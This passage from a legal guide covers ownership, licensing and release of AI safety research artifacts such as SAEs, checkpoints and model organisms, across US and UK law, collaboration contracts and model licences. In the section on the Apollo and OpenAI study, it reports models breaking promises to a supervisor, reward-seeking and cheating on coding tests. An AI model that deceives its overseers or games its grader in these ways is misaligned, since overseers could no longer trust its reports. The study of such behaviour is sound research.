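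British law defines a joint work more narrowly. The authors' contributions must not be distinct, as Bird & Bird explain, and if they are, each author has a separate copyright. Two people who keep rewriting each other's code may create a joint work, but they probably don't if one writes the data loader and the other writes the scoring module, even if they planned the program together. Each contribution must also be authorial. Slaughter and May describe a 1998 case in which someone worked extensively on a program's specification and on finding and fixing its errors, but was not a joint author.

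#### One script in two countries

Suppose a researcher at the university and an engineer at the laboratory write an evaluation script together, each revising the other's code. Their employers own the copyright jointly and have no agreement about it. A year later the university wants to put the script online under an open-source licence. The laboratory would rather keep it private.

In the United States, the university can go ahead with the release. The committee report says each co-owner may independently use the work or license its use, but must account to the others for any profits. The University of California's *Joint authorship and collective works* gives its researchers the same advice about non-exclusive licences, which include open-source licences. The university earns nothing from the release, so it has no profits to share. The laboratory can't sue it for infringement, because a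 co-owner can't infringe its own copyright.

In Britain, the university needs the laboratory's consent. Under *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, Section 173* (1988), whenever the copyright owner's licence is required, all the joint owners must grant it. In *Cescinsky v George Routledge* (1916), the court held that a co-owner who has not consented can get an injunction against the other co-owner or against the person who received the supposed licence. The laboratory could therefore have the script taken down, and people who had already copied it would have no valid licence.

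A project with partners in Britain and the United States should not rely on the American rule, because users in Britain will make copies there, and a British court would probably ask whether both owners had licensed those copies.

A single co-owner in the United States still cannot grant an exclusive licence to the whole work, because its own right is not exclusive. It also cannot waive the other co-owners' claims for past infringement. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Licensing Rights in Jointly Owned Copyrights* describes *Davis v. Blige*, where a co-author of two songs transferred his rights with effect from the date they were written, to validate the singer Mary J. Blige's earlier uses. The appeals court held that the retroactive transfer did not defeat the other co-owner's claims. So if a university posts a jointly owned dataset without a licence and adds one later, the licence might not protect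 against the other owners' claims anyone who copied the dataset in between.

A few judges have suggested, without having to decide the point, that a co-owner cannot grant a licence that would substantially destroy the work's value. The laboratory could try this argument if it had planned to sell the script, since hardly anyone will pay for software that is free online. Lazerow doubts that such a licence would be void, and argues that the other owner should instead recover the loss from the co-owner who granted it. On that view, the script would stay online but the university might have to compensate the laboratory.

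A contract can remove this freedom. If the university licensed the script after promising not to do so without consent, it would be liable to the laboratory. According to Lazerow, the licensees could still rely on the licence unless they knew about the promise. The laboratory may therefore be unable to undo a release, which is another reason to be careful beforehand.

#### Patents

US patent law gives co-owners even more freedom. Unless they have agreed otherwise, section 262 (govinfo, *Title 35—Patents*) lets each co-owner make, use or sell the invention without the others' consent and without accounting to them for profits. The section does not mention licences, but the federal appeals court for patents held in *Schering v. Roussel-UCLAF* (1997) that a co-owner may also grant them without the others' consent.

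In Britain, a co-owner of a patent can use the invention for its own benefit without the others' consent or any payment to them, but needs their consent to license the patent or assign its share. According to the UK Intellectual Property Office's notes on *Section 36*, using an independent contractor can count as the co-owner's own use if the arrangement is not in substance a licence. Co-owners hold equal shares unless they agree otherwise, regardless of how much each contributed. In *Hughes v Paxman* (2006), the Court of Appeal held that the comptroller, who heads the patent office, can order a licence when co-owners are deadlocked. The comptroller later found no deadlock in that case and made no order.

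Patent co-ownership can affect a code release even when nobody disputes the copyright. Some open-source licences, such as Apache 2.0, include a patent licence from each contributor. A British university that co-owns a patent on the method in its code would need its partner's consent to grant that licence.

The default positions are as follows:

| Right | Can a co-owner use it alone? | Can it license others alone? | Must it share the proceeds? |
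|---|---|---|---|
| US copyright | Yes | Yes, but not exclusively | Yes for licence fees; the position on its own use is disputed |
| UK copyright | No | No | The owners settle this when they consent |
| US patent | Yes | Yes, but not exclusively | No |
| UK patent | Yes | No | No for its own use |

Partners can replace most of these defaults with one sentence stating that each joint owner may use the results and license them to anyone, including the public, without consent or payment. Under Horizon Europe's rules, unless the joint owners agree otherwise, each can license outsiders non-exclusively after giving the others 45 days' notice and fair and reasonable compensation, but those outsiders cannot sub-license. This works for a deal with one company but suits a free public release poorly, because the release brings in no income to compensate the other owners and users expect to pass the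 files on.

If no IP right covers an artifact, assigning it or owning it jointly achieves little. Partners who share an SAE should therefore also spell out what each may do with the file.

### Access rights

Access rights are permissions to use material that a partner does not own. A partner may need someone else's background to do its share of the project, and later to use the project's results. It may also want to use another partner's results in its own research or products.

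Access during the project is the least controversial kind. Horizon Europe requires beneficiaries to grant each other free access to the background and results that they need for their own tasks. The exceptions are for background. Its owner can charge for access if the other beneficiaries agree, and can restrict access by informing them, but must arrange either before signing the grant agreement. IP Helpdesk's *Consortium Agreements*, a set of training slides from the EU's IP advice service, recommends writing such restrictions into the list of background. A laboratory with a closed model might state that only named researchers can use it, only on the laboratory's own servers, and only until a fixed date.

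The university faces a harder problem after the project ends, when it still needs the laboratory's model for new experiments with its SAE. Horizon Europe gives beneficiaries access to each other's background if they need it to exploit their own results, on "fair and reasonable" conditions and again subject to any restrictions that the owner declared at the start. A partner normally has to request access within a year of the project's end. Exploitation includes further research as well as selling things, so a university that only wants to keep studying its SAE may have to pay for access to the model.

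Much then depends on the word "needed". DESCA, a widely used model agreement between partners in EU projects, treats background as needed for exploitation only if using the results without it would be technically or legally impossible. This test is hard for most materials to meet, but the model behind an SAE meets it easily, because no other model produces the activations the SAE was trained on. The laboratory's training library does not meet it, because the university could write another one.

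Other contracts give partners less access to background IP. The UK's Model Collaboration Agreement 4A licenses it only for the project. In the Oxford alliance, EIT has to negotiate a licence if it needs Oxford's background IP to develop the results further, starting from a template in the agreement. A right to negotiate is useful, but it does not guarantee an acceptable price.

Access rights to results usually depend on whether the use is research or commercial, but safety work can be hard to classify. If the laboratory uses the university's SAE to monitor a model that it sells, the purpose is safety but the use is probably commercial. The same problem arises when a non-profit charges companies to test their models or a university does paid consultancy. The partners would do better to list the permitted activities in advance than to argue later about whether a use is commercial. For example,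 they could agree that each partner may use the SAE in published research, in testing for clients and in monitoring its own models, but may not sell access to it.

#### The competition rule

Competition law gives companies another reason to grant access. EU law prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but Regulation 2023/1066 automatically exempts many research and development agreements. One of its conditions is that all parties have full access to the final results, for further research and for exploitation, as soon as the results are available. If the parties charge each other, the price must not be so high that it effectively prevents access. Universities and research institutes can agree to use the results only for further research. In 2022, Britain adopted its own exemption with a similar condition.

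For competing companies, the exemption also requires a combined market share of no more than 25%. It does not apply if the agreement stops a party from doing independent research in the same field after the project ends. Two AI laboratories that developed a monitoring method together could therefore lose the exemption by agreeing that neither would work on monitoring again without the other.

An agreement outside the exemption is not automatically illegal, but the parties have to assess it individually. An ownership rule like Oxford's is not necessarily a problem, because the university keeps its research rights. A contract that left a university with no access to the results would not meet the condition.

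### Whether "internal research use" allows a public release

Many contracts license a result to the partner that does not own it for "internal research use" or something close to it. Suppose the laboratory owns the SAE, the university has such a licence, and the university's researchers want to post the weights so that others can check their paper.

A university licensed to use a model for "internal research" almost certainly can't post the weights for public download. "Internal" limits who may use the file, and a public download page would open it to anyone. "Research" limits the purpose, but the university cannot control what people do with the weights after downloading them. A licence to use the file also does not normally cover distributing copies or granting permissions to others. If the university attached a release licence, it would be granting permissions that it may not have.

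It is also reasonable to argue that releasing the weights is part of doing research in this field, because other researchers often cannot check a claim about SAE features without the SAE. This argument is stronger if the contract allows "academic and research purposes" without the word "internal", and stronger still if another clause lets the university publish the results. Under a definition like the one in Agreement 4A, results include data and software, so a right to publish them could cover more than a written account.

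Even then, permission to disclose a file does not necessarily include permission to let others copy and adapt it. A laboratory could accept that the university was entitled to publish the weights and still object to the open-source licence attached to them. No court seems to have decided what "internal research use" means for model weights, but the wording is clear enough that a university would be unwise to risk a lawsuit over it.

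Doubts about copyright in weights do not rescue the university, because posting the file would still break its promise to keep its use internal.

It is less clear whether some kinds of sharing short of publication count as internal. Storing the weights on a rented cloud server probably does if the provider only hosts them for the university. Sending them to a journal's referees probably doesn't, and giving them to a colleague who has moved to another university almost certainly doesn't. A short definition of "internal" can settle in advance whether it covers contractors, visiting researchers and referees.

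### What an express right to publish needs

An express right avoids most of these arguments. A clause for the invented project could read as follows:

> Each partner may publish the artifacts listed in Schedule 2 and may license them to the public for any purpose, including commercial use. This permission covers all rights the partners hold in those artifacts, including rights in any background they contain. It is free and irrevocable, and continues after the project ends. A partner may publish 30 days after sending the others the files and the proposed licence, unless another partner objects in writing within that time on a ground listed in Schedule 3.

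Schedule 2 should name specific files, because the terms "results" and "research outputs" caused the uncertainty. It might list the final SAE weights, the training code, the feature labels and the evaluation prompts. The stored activations need a separate decision, since they can reveal more about the model and the prompts than the SAE does.

The reference to background is necessary for the training code, because a university cannot usefully release code that still contains a few unlicensed functions from the laboratory's library. For the fine-tuned checkpoint, however, the same words would authorise the university to publish the laboratory's entire model. The laboratory would want to leave the checkpoint out of the schedule, or list only an adapter, a small file of weight changes that works only with the original model.

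Unlike a right to use or disclose, this clause lets the university license the artifact to the public. If the laboratory will accept only non-commercial releases, the contract should state that so the university can decide whether such a release is worth making. The permission has to be irrevocable because users will build on the artifact and the university cannot recall their copies. It should also bind anyone who later buys the laboratory's rights.

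Schedule 3 should list the grounds on which a partner can object to a release. Likely grounds are that the files contain confidential information or personal data, that a partner needs a short delay to file a patent application, and that the release would break an upstream licence. Safety should also be a ground, because a model organism trained to do something harmful may be unsafe to release even if it is worth studying. For each ground, the contract should state what happens next, such as removal of the confidential part or a delay of no more than 60 days. Otherwise an objection that nobody resolves can become a permanent veto.

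The partners should also provide that an artifact stops being confidential once someone has properly released it under the clause. Otherwise, the university could have a licence to publish the SAE under one section of the contract and a duty to keep it secret under another. The clause cannot grant rights that belong to others, so anyone relying on it still has to check the terms on the base model and on any outside data.

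### What programmes and funders publish

Public pages from AI safety programmes often state the hope of openness more clearly than the legal means of achieving it. For example, *Academic Engagement*, from the UK AI Security Institute (the AI Safety Institute until 2025), invites academics to join projects that usually last four to six months, sometimes with funding or computing power. It states that results will be "shared in the public domain" through joint papers, open-source code, public datasets or competitions.

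This commitment is welcome, but it does not settle what happens to a particular artifact. It offers the forms of sharing as alternatives, so a project that produced a joint paper and kept its code private would apparently satisfy it. "Public domain" also cannot have its strict legal meaning here, since open-source code normally has a copyright owner who licenses it. An academic who wants to release weights should make sure the project agreement names them.

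Apart Lab, which brings AI safety researchers together on joint projects, asks all its members to accept an agreement and to state the capacity in which they are joining. Capacity matters for ownership because a volunteer may own the code they write, while a university employee doing the same work may already have given the university a claim to it. The employee should compare the university's terms with Apart Lab's agreement before contributing.

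The terms of a fellowship or studentship may change with the project. Oxford owns the results under the standard terms of its EIT Centre for Doctoral Training in Fundamentals of AI. But if an alliance project agreement names a student from the centre, the alliance's terms apply instead, and EIT owns the results of that project. The same student could therefore train one SAE for a thesis chapter, which Oxford can release, and another for an alliance project, which Oxford can release only with EIT's approval. The student should find out which agreement applies before training either SAE, and keep the code and data for the two projects separate.

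## What may leave a partner's closed model

When the base model is closed, an outside researcher may own an artifact but have no copy to post. The developer decides how much access the researcher has to the model, which affects which artifacts can exist, who holds the files and which contract covers them.

### Levels of access

Most outsiders use a closed model through its API (application programming interface), which lets their programs send text to the developer's servers and receive the model's replies. At the other extreme, a developer may let a visiting researcher work with the weights on the developer's own machines. The table covers these two arrangements and three in between.

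| Access | Contract that usually governs it | Artifacts that can exist | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API | The developer's standard service terms | Transcripts, datasets, test code, small models trained on the replies | The researcher |
| Special API, for example to an unreleased model | The service terms plus an access or confidentiality agreement | The same, but the transcripts may be confidential | The researcher, often with limits on storage |
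| Fine-tuning through the API | The service terms, sometimes with extra conditions | A fine-tuned model and its training data | The developer holds the model, the researcher the data |
| Activations | A negotiated research agreement | SAEs, transcoders and probes (simple classifiers that read activations) | Whoever trains them, unless the agreement says otherwise |
| Weights on the developer's machines | A collaboration or visitor agreement | All of the above, plus fully retrained checkpoints | The developer, until it approves a transfer |

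To fine-tune a model through an API, a researcher uploads examples and the developer trains a private copy of its model on them. The researcher can call that copy by name but cannot download it. If the developer later retires the base model or closes the account, nobody outside the developer can run the model organism that the paper describes. The researcher should at least keep the training data, which may be enough to make a similar model from another base.

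A customer may have a file without the right to release it. Some services require customers to install the developer's software on their own systems. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, allow customers to copy and run this software but not to modify or redistribute it, and customers must delete it when the contract ends. For open-source components, customers keep the wider rights that the open-source licence gives. A university that publishes a complete copy of its experimental setup should therefore check whether the copy includes any restricted software.

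### Who owns the outputs

Under the OpenAI Services Agreement, the company's contract for businesses and developers, the customer "owns all Output", and OpenAI "hereby assigns" to the customer any rights it has in that output. This wording comes from a version marked 050125, apparently for May 1, 2025. The current agreement took effect on January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. The copy ConductAtlas captured in August 2026 contains the same assignment.

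"Hereby assigns" transfers rights immediately, as did similar wording in the case Stanford lost. But the clause covers only OpenAI's rights "if any", and a machine-written reply may carry no rights.

OpenAI's service terms, which override the main agreement where the two conflict, exclude the audio of ChatGPT's voice conversations from the rights assigned to customers. Customers may use that audio only for non-commercial purposes and may not distribute it as a separate recording. A team studying how a model flatters people in speech could therefore have trouble publishing its recordings. OpenAI also warns in these terms that generated code may be subject to other people's licences.

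According to ConductAtlas's summary, Anthropic's Commercial Terms effective June 17, 2025 also make the customer the owner of outputs and assign Anthropic's interest in them. Google instead said in its 2025 Gemini API terms that it would not claim ownership of the content its models generate.

Ownership therefore seldom prevents a researcher from publishing a model's replies. The more difficult restriction concerns what the researcher may build with them.

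### When a research model "competes"

OpenAI's 2025 agreement bars customers from using "Output to develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services". Anthropic's Commercial Terms, as ConductAtlas reproduces them, bar customers from using its services "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". Anthropic's contract for schools uses the same words. Google's 2025 Gemini API terms also barred customers from using the service to develop models that compete with it.

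Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, most later changes do not apply to an order form that the company and the customer have already signed. Two universities using the same API may therefore have agreed to different wording, depending on when they signed. Each should read its own version before a release, especially the exceptions.

OpenAI's agreement does not define "compete", and no court seems to have decided whether a research model competes. The answer probably differs among the three kinds of model that safety researchers are most likely to build.

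#### A small classifier

Suppose the university trains a small classifier to recognise evasive answers, using several thousand replies from an OpenAI model. The 2025 agreement exempts models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data", but only if the customer does not distribute them or make them commercially available to others. The university can therefore use the classifier in its own experiments, but it loses the exemption if it posts the weights.

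Posting them is not automatically a breach, because the ban covers only models that compete. A classifier that detects evasive answers in one experiment hardly competes with a general-purpose model. A general filter for harmful text is a harder case, because OpenAI offers developers a moderation model that does much the same job. The exemption suggests that OpenAI thinks some classifiers would otherwise compete.

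#### A sparse autoencoder

An ordinary API customer cannot train an SAE on a closed model's activations, because the API does not return them. The customer could feed the closed model's output to an open-weight model and train an SAE on that model's activations. This arguably uses output to develop an AI model, but an SAE cannot generate text, so it is difficult to see what it competes with.

If the developer supplies activations, the more serious obstacle is a ban on reverse engineering, like the one in the NIST consortium's agreement. OpenAI's ban covers attempts to discover the "underlying components" of its services. The research agreement should therefore state that the partners may train SAEs on the activations, and that this permission overrides the standard terms.

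#### A deliberately flawed model

A model organism is the hardest of the three to classify. Suppose the non-profit fine-tunes an open-weight chat model on replies from Anthropic's Claude to make the model flatter users and deny doing so. Few people would want to buy such a model, but it can probably still write code and answer questions, and training on Claude's replies may even have made it better at both.

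This model arguably competes with Claude if "competing" refers to what a model can do, but not if it refers to the market its maker is aiming at. The second reading seems more natural to me, though perhaps less so to a cautious lawyer, and the first isn't absurd.

The risk is lower if a model learns only the flaw from the replies, and higher if the replies include thousands of general-purpose answers. A non-profit is probably not automatically exempt, because both companies' bans also depend on what the customer builds.

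#### Exceptions and penalties

OpenAI's 2025 agreement has no general exception for research. It exempts only undistributed classifiers and the fine-tuning of models that OpenAI offers for that purpose. Anthropic's ban does not apply to anything the company has "expressly approved", so a researcher can ask for approval. The request should describe the model, the replies used to train it and the planned release licence, since approval to build a model may not cover publishing it.

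A customer that breaks OpenAI's restrictions can lose its access. It can also become liable for indirect losses, which the agreement otherwise excludes. Its liability is still capped at twelve months' payments unless the breach was grossly negligent or wilful, so a university that spends little on the API may worry more about losing its account in the middle of a project.

### Why a developer may refuse

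Even if the collaboration contract gives the university ownership of an SAE trained on the laboratory's closed model, the laboratory may refuse to let the file leave its machines. The model's weights can be a trade secret, and the SAE reveals something about them and the activations calculated from them, even though it contains neither.

If the activations at some layer are lists of *d* numbers and the SAE has *m* features, the part of the SAE that rebuilds the activations is a *d* × *m* table of numbers. Anyone who opens the file can read off *d*, the model's width, which gives a competitor a clue to the model's size and running cost. Each column is a direction, the pattern of numbers that one feature adds to the activations. With the labels, the file would also show which direction corresponds to concealment, for example. That could help somebody who later stole the weights find the behaviour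 and suppress or strengthen it.

A probe also reveals the model's width, and an adapter reveals the dimensions of the parts it changes. None of these files is enough to reconstruct the model. A large set of stored activations is more sensitive, because it pairs each text with the model's internal response and could help someone train an imitation.

Developers care about details as small as a model's width. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, worked out the widths of several OpenAI models using only the ordinary API. They published the figures for two older models but withheld the one for GPT-3.5 Turbo at OpenAI's request.

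Secrecy does not justify withholding every artifact. Feature labels and evaluation prompts usually reveal little about how a model was built, and a developer cannot sensibly refuse to release an SAE because it shows a model width that the company has already published. Researchers should therefore ask the developer to decide on each file separately, since a blanket refusal may cover much material that needs no protection.

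### The Apollo and OpenAI study

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026) is a practical example. In this joint study, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, studied whether reinforcement learning teaches models to please their grader, the automated process that scores their answers during training. They used unfinished checkpoints from an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training.

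The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a checkpoint on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its coding task.

A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

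An outsider could not have run this experiment through the ordinary API, which does not offer unfinished checkpoints. Jenny Nitishinskaya, who led the work at OpenAI, did most of the training.

#### What the partners published

Apollo has published the synthetic documents on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. The main experiments used 24 collections of about 4,600 documents each. The documents describe made-up preferences about things like quotation marks in code, so they reveal nothing about o3's internal workings. The paper also includes the training settings for the open-weight models, short descriptions of the evaluations and a selection of transcripts.

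The partners have not announced a release of the fine-tuned o3 models. The tests of coding style alone required 36 models for each of four checkpoints. The team retrained o3's full weights instead of training adapters, so publishing even one of these models would amount to publishing a version of o3.

Neither the paper's main text nor OpenAI's announcement, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, says why they are private. OpenAI does not publish o3's weights, which is probably a sufficient reason. The lack of safety training would be another.

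The study also used open-weight models. The team trained adapters for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to make three model organisms, each of which tried to please a different authority. The announcement does not mention releasing these either, although the argument for secrecy is much weaker for them. Two other models, trained to cheat on coding tests, came from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Redwood shared them before publishing its own paper about them, so Apollo would presumably have needed Redwood's permission to post them.

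### Whether outsiders can check the results

Researchers object that others cannot properly check claims that depend on an artifact they cannot inspect. This is partly true of the Apollo study. Anyone with enough computing power can train gpt-oss-120b on the published documents and see whether it sides with the grader. But outsiders cannot repeat the work on o3, which is the study's only evidence that this tendency grew during a real company's training run.

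People without access to the o3 copies also cannot fill the gaps in the study. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that they did not broadly compare the original and fine-tuned models on unrelated prompts, so the fine-tuning may have changed more than the intended beliefs. Somebody with access to the copies could make that comparison. If they also had the activations, they could look for an internal representation of the grader and check whether it becomes stronger between the early and late checkpoints.

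*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors who see only a model's replies miss problems they could find with access to its internals, and that developers can limit the risk of leaks through technical, physical and legal safeguards.

Private sharing can provide some of this checking without a public release. The two Redwood models gave Apollo a test it had not designed. In one comparison, cheating training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points for the gpt-oss model, but only from 2 to 15 for the one based on Kimi K2.5. This matched Redwood's impression of which model had absorbed the training more.

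Special access can also lead to findings that a developer may not welcome. The evaluation organisation METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. Højmark and colleagues report that METR detected more cheating in it than in any other public model it had tried on the same setup.

#### Access programmes and safe harbours

OpenAI and Anthropic have both run programmes that give outside researchers free API credits. The credits make experiments cheaper, but alone they give only ordinary access under the ordinary terms, without activations or permission to publish a model that might compete with the provider's.

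Another problem is that researchers who test a model for dangerous behaviour may break its usage rules. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, proposed that developers promise not to sue people who do such research in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. They also proposed that developers protect these researchers' accounts from suspension.

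Both promises would help researchers who have to provoke harmful replies to study them, but neither would require a developer to hand over an SAE or a checkpoint. A promise about testing also might not cover publishing a model trained on those replies.

#### What to ask for in the contract

Partners in a joint project can negotiate more than a public programme offers. If files must stay on the laboratory's machines, the contract could let named outside researchers run tests there, or require the laboratory to run their prompts and return the replies. The partners might also agree to repeat the main experiment on an open-weight model, as Anthropic did with its model organism from the auditing game.

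The contract should also state how long the laboratory must keep the files. Three years would give other researchers time to read the paper, find a possible mistake and ask for another test. If the laboratory deletes the checkpoints a month after publication, even its own staff may be unable to carry out such a test.

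## How open-weight model licences reach what is built on the model

A partner that downloads an open-weight model has its own copy of the weights, so it doesn't need approval to move a checkpoint off a company's machines. But it accepts a licence it had no part in writing. Some of these licences require little more than a copyright notice, while others extend to models that contain none of the original weights.

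Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 2026. Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, covered 223 of them, and the MIT licence covered 63. There were 106 models with a use policy, which lists forbidden uses. Another 75 had no explicit licence.

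### The main clauses

The table compares those two licences with three custom ones. The first is Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025). The second is Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, last modified on April 1, 2026, which covers the first three generations of Gemma models. The third is the *Qwen Community License 1.0* (2026), which Alibaba's Qwen team uses for its Qwen3.8-Flash-Next model.

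| Clause | Llama 4 | Gemma 1 to 3 | Apache 2.0 | MIT | Qwen Community 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Use, adapt and distribute; not transferable | Use, adapt and distribute | Use, adapt, distribute and sublicense; irrevocable; includes patents | Use, adapt, distribute, sublicense and sell | As MIT, but some AI businesses need a separate licence for commercial use |
| Definition of a derivative | None | "Model Derivatives", including some imitations | Original works based on the licensed work, except separable ones | None | None |
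| What a distributor must pass on | The licence and a notice file | The terms, binding use restrictions, a notice file and notes on changed files | The licence, existing notices and notes on changed files | Copyright and permission notice | Copyright and permission notice |
| Naming | "Built with Llama"; "Llama" first in some model names | None | None | None | Model name on the interface of very large commercial products |
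| Use policy | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Termination | Meta may end the licence for a breach; the user must delete the Llama materials | Google may end it for a breach; the user must delete Gemma and all Model Derivatives | The patent licence ends if the user brings certain patent claims | No clause | No clause |
| Ownership of modifications | The user, subject to Meta's rights | No express rule; users may add their own IP statement | No transfer to the licensor | No clause | No clause |

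Apache 2.0, MIT and the Qwen licence let a university sublicense, so it can pass on the permission it received. Meta's licence is non-transferable and does not mention sublicensing. If a university gives a fine-tuned Llama 4 model to a laboratory, the university can license its own changes, but the laboratory needs Meta's permission for the rest, which it normally gets by accepting Meta's licence.

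If a company and its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly users just before Llama 4 came out, the licence gives the company no rights unless Meta chooses to grant them. A university could therefore build an artifact on Llama 4 that a partner above this threshold has no right to run.

#### European partners

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* also excludes many European partners. It does not extend the main licence rights in multimodal models, which process images as well as text, to individuals domiciled in the EU or companies with their principal place of business there. Both released Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, are multimodal, so the exclusion applies to both.

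Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* says that a non-EU company may let staff in an EU office work on these models, and that an EU resident may use them in a job for a non-EU company. An EU affiliate may not take part in development, but people in the EU may use finished products that contain the models.

A Belgian university could argue that it isn't a "company", but that would be a weak basis for a two-year project. Meta's answer about employees does not clearly cover a French doctoral student at a British university, who may not be an employee. Meta invites researchers whose use is prohibited or doubtful to ask for permission, and both the university and the student would be wise to do so. The restriction does not affect the AuditBench models, because Llama 3.3 70B handles only text.

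### What counts as a derivative

Google's terms for the older Gemma models apply to "Model Derivatives", which covers modifications to Gemma, works based on Gemma, and certain other models that imitate it.

A modification is the simplest case. If the university fine-tunes Gemma 3 and saves the new weights, the result is a modified Gemma.

Google's Gemma terms do not define "works based on Gemma". US copyright law describes a derivative work in almost the same words, which suggests that the work has to contain something from the original. But the terms do not refer to the copyright definition, and a broader reading could include anything whose makers started from Gemma. An SAE is hard to classify because it contains none of Gemma's weights.

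The rule on imitation is the broadest, covering any other machine learning model created by transferring patterns from Gemma's weights, parameters, operations or outputs, if the purpose is to make that model "perform similarly to Gemma". Google's two examples are training the new model to match Gemma's intermediate representations and training it on text that Gemma generated.

Suppose the university trains a small model on 50,000 Gemma answers so that it will answer questions as Gemma does. That model is a Model Derivative, even though none of its weights were copied from Gemma. If the university uses the same answers to train a classifier that recognises evasive replies, the classifier is probably not a Model Derivative, because it isn't meant to perform like Gemma.

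A model organism is harder to classify. The non-profit might ask Gemma to write several thousand flattering replies and then fine-tune a Qwen model on them. The Qwen model learns a pattern from Gemma's output, but it probably falls outside the definition because the researchers want it to have a particular flaw rather than to match Gemma. Google could reply that the model now flatters people just as Gemma did when asked, and the terms do not specify how similar the two models must be.

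The definition of Model Derivative expressly excludes outputs, and Google claims no rights in them, so the university can publish the 50,000 answers without attaching the Gemma terms. If a stranger then trains a Gemma-like model on those answers, that model is a Model Derivative. Under the terms, anyone who uses a Model Derivative accepts Google's conditions, so the stranger would accept them by running their own model, perhaps without having heard of them. A court would probably want some evidence that the stranger knew about the conditions.

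Meta's licence refers to "derivative works" without defining them. In its FAQ, Meta treats a tool built with Llama as a derivative work, but accepts that a model trained only on Llama's synthetic data may not be based on Llama or incorporate it. Apache 2.0 defines the term more narrowly, requiring the changes to amount to an original work of authorship. It's unclear whether fine-tuning meets that test, but this matters little because the licence's light conditions apply to modified copies anyway.

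Custom licences often leave the same gap. Duan (2025), in *A new kind of badgeware license?*, asked what "derivative works" meant in the licence for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 model. Duan also asked whether the licence would apply to somebody who used Kimi only to clean a dataset and then trained a different model on that dataset. Neither question can be answered from the licence text.

### The Llama naming rule

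Under Meta's Llama 4 licence, anyone who uses the model "or any outputs or results" from it to create, train, fine-tune or otherwise improve an AI model must put "Llama" at the beginning of that model's name if they distribute it.

The naming rule applies even if the new model is not a derivative of Llama. In Meta's own example, a developer uses Llama 3.1 to write a synthetic dataset, trains its own model on the data, and must give that model a name in the form "Llama Xxxx". The developer does not have to meet the separate duty to display "Built with Llama", because the new model does not contain Llama.

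The words "otherwise improve" extend the rule to minor uses. Suppose the non-profit uses Llama 4 to grade 2,000 training answers written by people, deletes the 500 with the lowest grades and fine-tunes a Qwen model on the rest. The training data contains none of Llama's text, but the grades are outputs, and the non-profit used them to improve a model. Read literally, the licence requires the fine-tuned Qwen model's name to start with "Llama". The rule has no exception for small contributions or for research, and it could also apply to a probe or an SAE if a court regarded those as AI models.

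MiniMax, another Chinese developer, has a similar rule, but it covers use of the "MiniMax Model Materials" and does not mention outputs. A team that trained only on answers from MiniMax's model could argue that it had not used the materials to train anything. One could counter that the team had to run the model to get the answers. If both rules apply to one model, its name would have to begin with both "Llama" and "MiniMax", and neither company has explained how to do this. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen License Agreement*, an older licence for some Qwen models, avoids the problem by asking for a line in the documentation instead of a prefix in the model's name.

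### Terms that must travel with the artifact

Flow-down terms are the conditions a distributor must pass on. Under MIT, a university that posts a fine-tuned model must include the original copyright and permission notice, but can put its own licence on its changes. Apache 2.0 is nearly as easy to comply with, although the university must also mark the files it changed.

The old Gemma terms require much more. The university has to give every recipient a copy of the terms and a notice file, and include Google's use restrictions in its own licence as an "enforceable provision". It may add other terms, but these must not conflict with Google's. An ordinary MIT or Apache 2.0 licence on a fine-tuned Gemma 3 model would conflict, because both permit uses that Google's policy forbids.

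Meta's licence similarly requires anyone who distributes Llama materials to include a copy of the agreement, and it makes compliance with the use policy a condition of use. Some of the policy's bans, such as the one on removing safety measures, may matter for model organisms.

A developer's choice of licence can also undermine its use policy. Chae and colleagues note that Alibaba publishes a usage policy for Qwen but releases most Qwen models under Apache 2.0, without mentioning the policy in the licence or the model's documentation. They argue that Apache's broad grant does not allow such restrictions. If they are right, a university that downloads one of these models from Hugging Face can rely on the Apache text, although it may have agreed to the policy separately, for example when opening an Alibaba account.

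### What happens when a licence ends

Meta and Google can each terminate its licence for any breach, even one as small as a missing notice file. The licences differ considerably in what the university must then delete.

After termination under the Gemma terms, a licensee must delete and stop distributing every copy of Gemma and every Model Derivative in its possession or control, including its fine-tuned checkpoints and any model it trained to imitate Gemma. It can keep its datasets of Gemma's answers, because outputs are not Model Derivatives and Google's statement that it claims no rights in them survives termination.

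Meta requires a former licensee to delete only the "Llama Materials", which the licence defines as Meta's model and documentation and any portion of them. A full fine-tuned checkpoint probably contains a portion of Llama, although a university might try to argue that training had changed every weight. An adapter probably does not, so the university could keep it but would have no Llama model to run it with. A separate model trained on Llama's answers is even less likely to fall under the deletion requirement.

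Llama 4 licences also end automatically if the licensee sues anyone claiming that Llama or its outputs infringe the licensee's IP. If a university's press sued Meta for training on its books, the university's computer science department could lose the right to use Llama.

The MIT licence has no termination clause. Someone who leaves out the required notice is not covered by the licence's permission, but can probably fix this for future copies by restoring the notice. The copyright licence in Apache 2.0 is irrevocable for those who follow its conditions.

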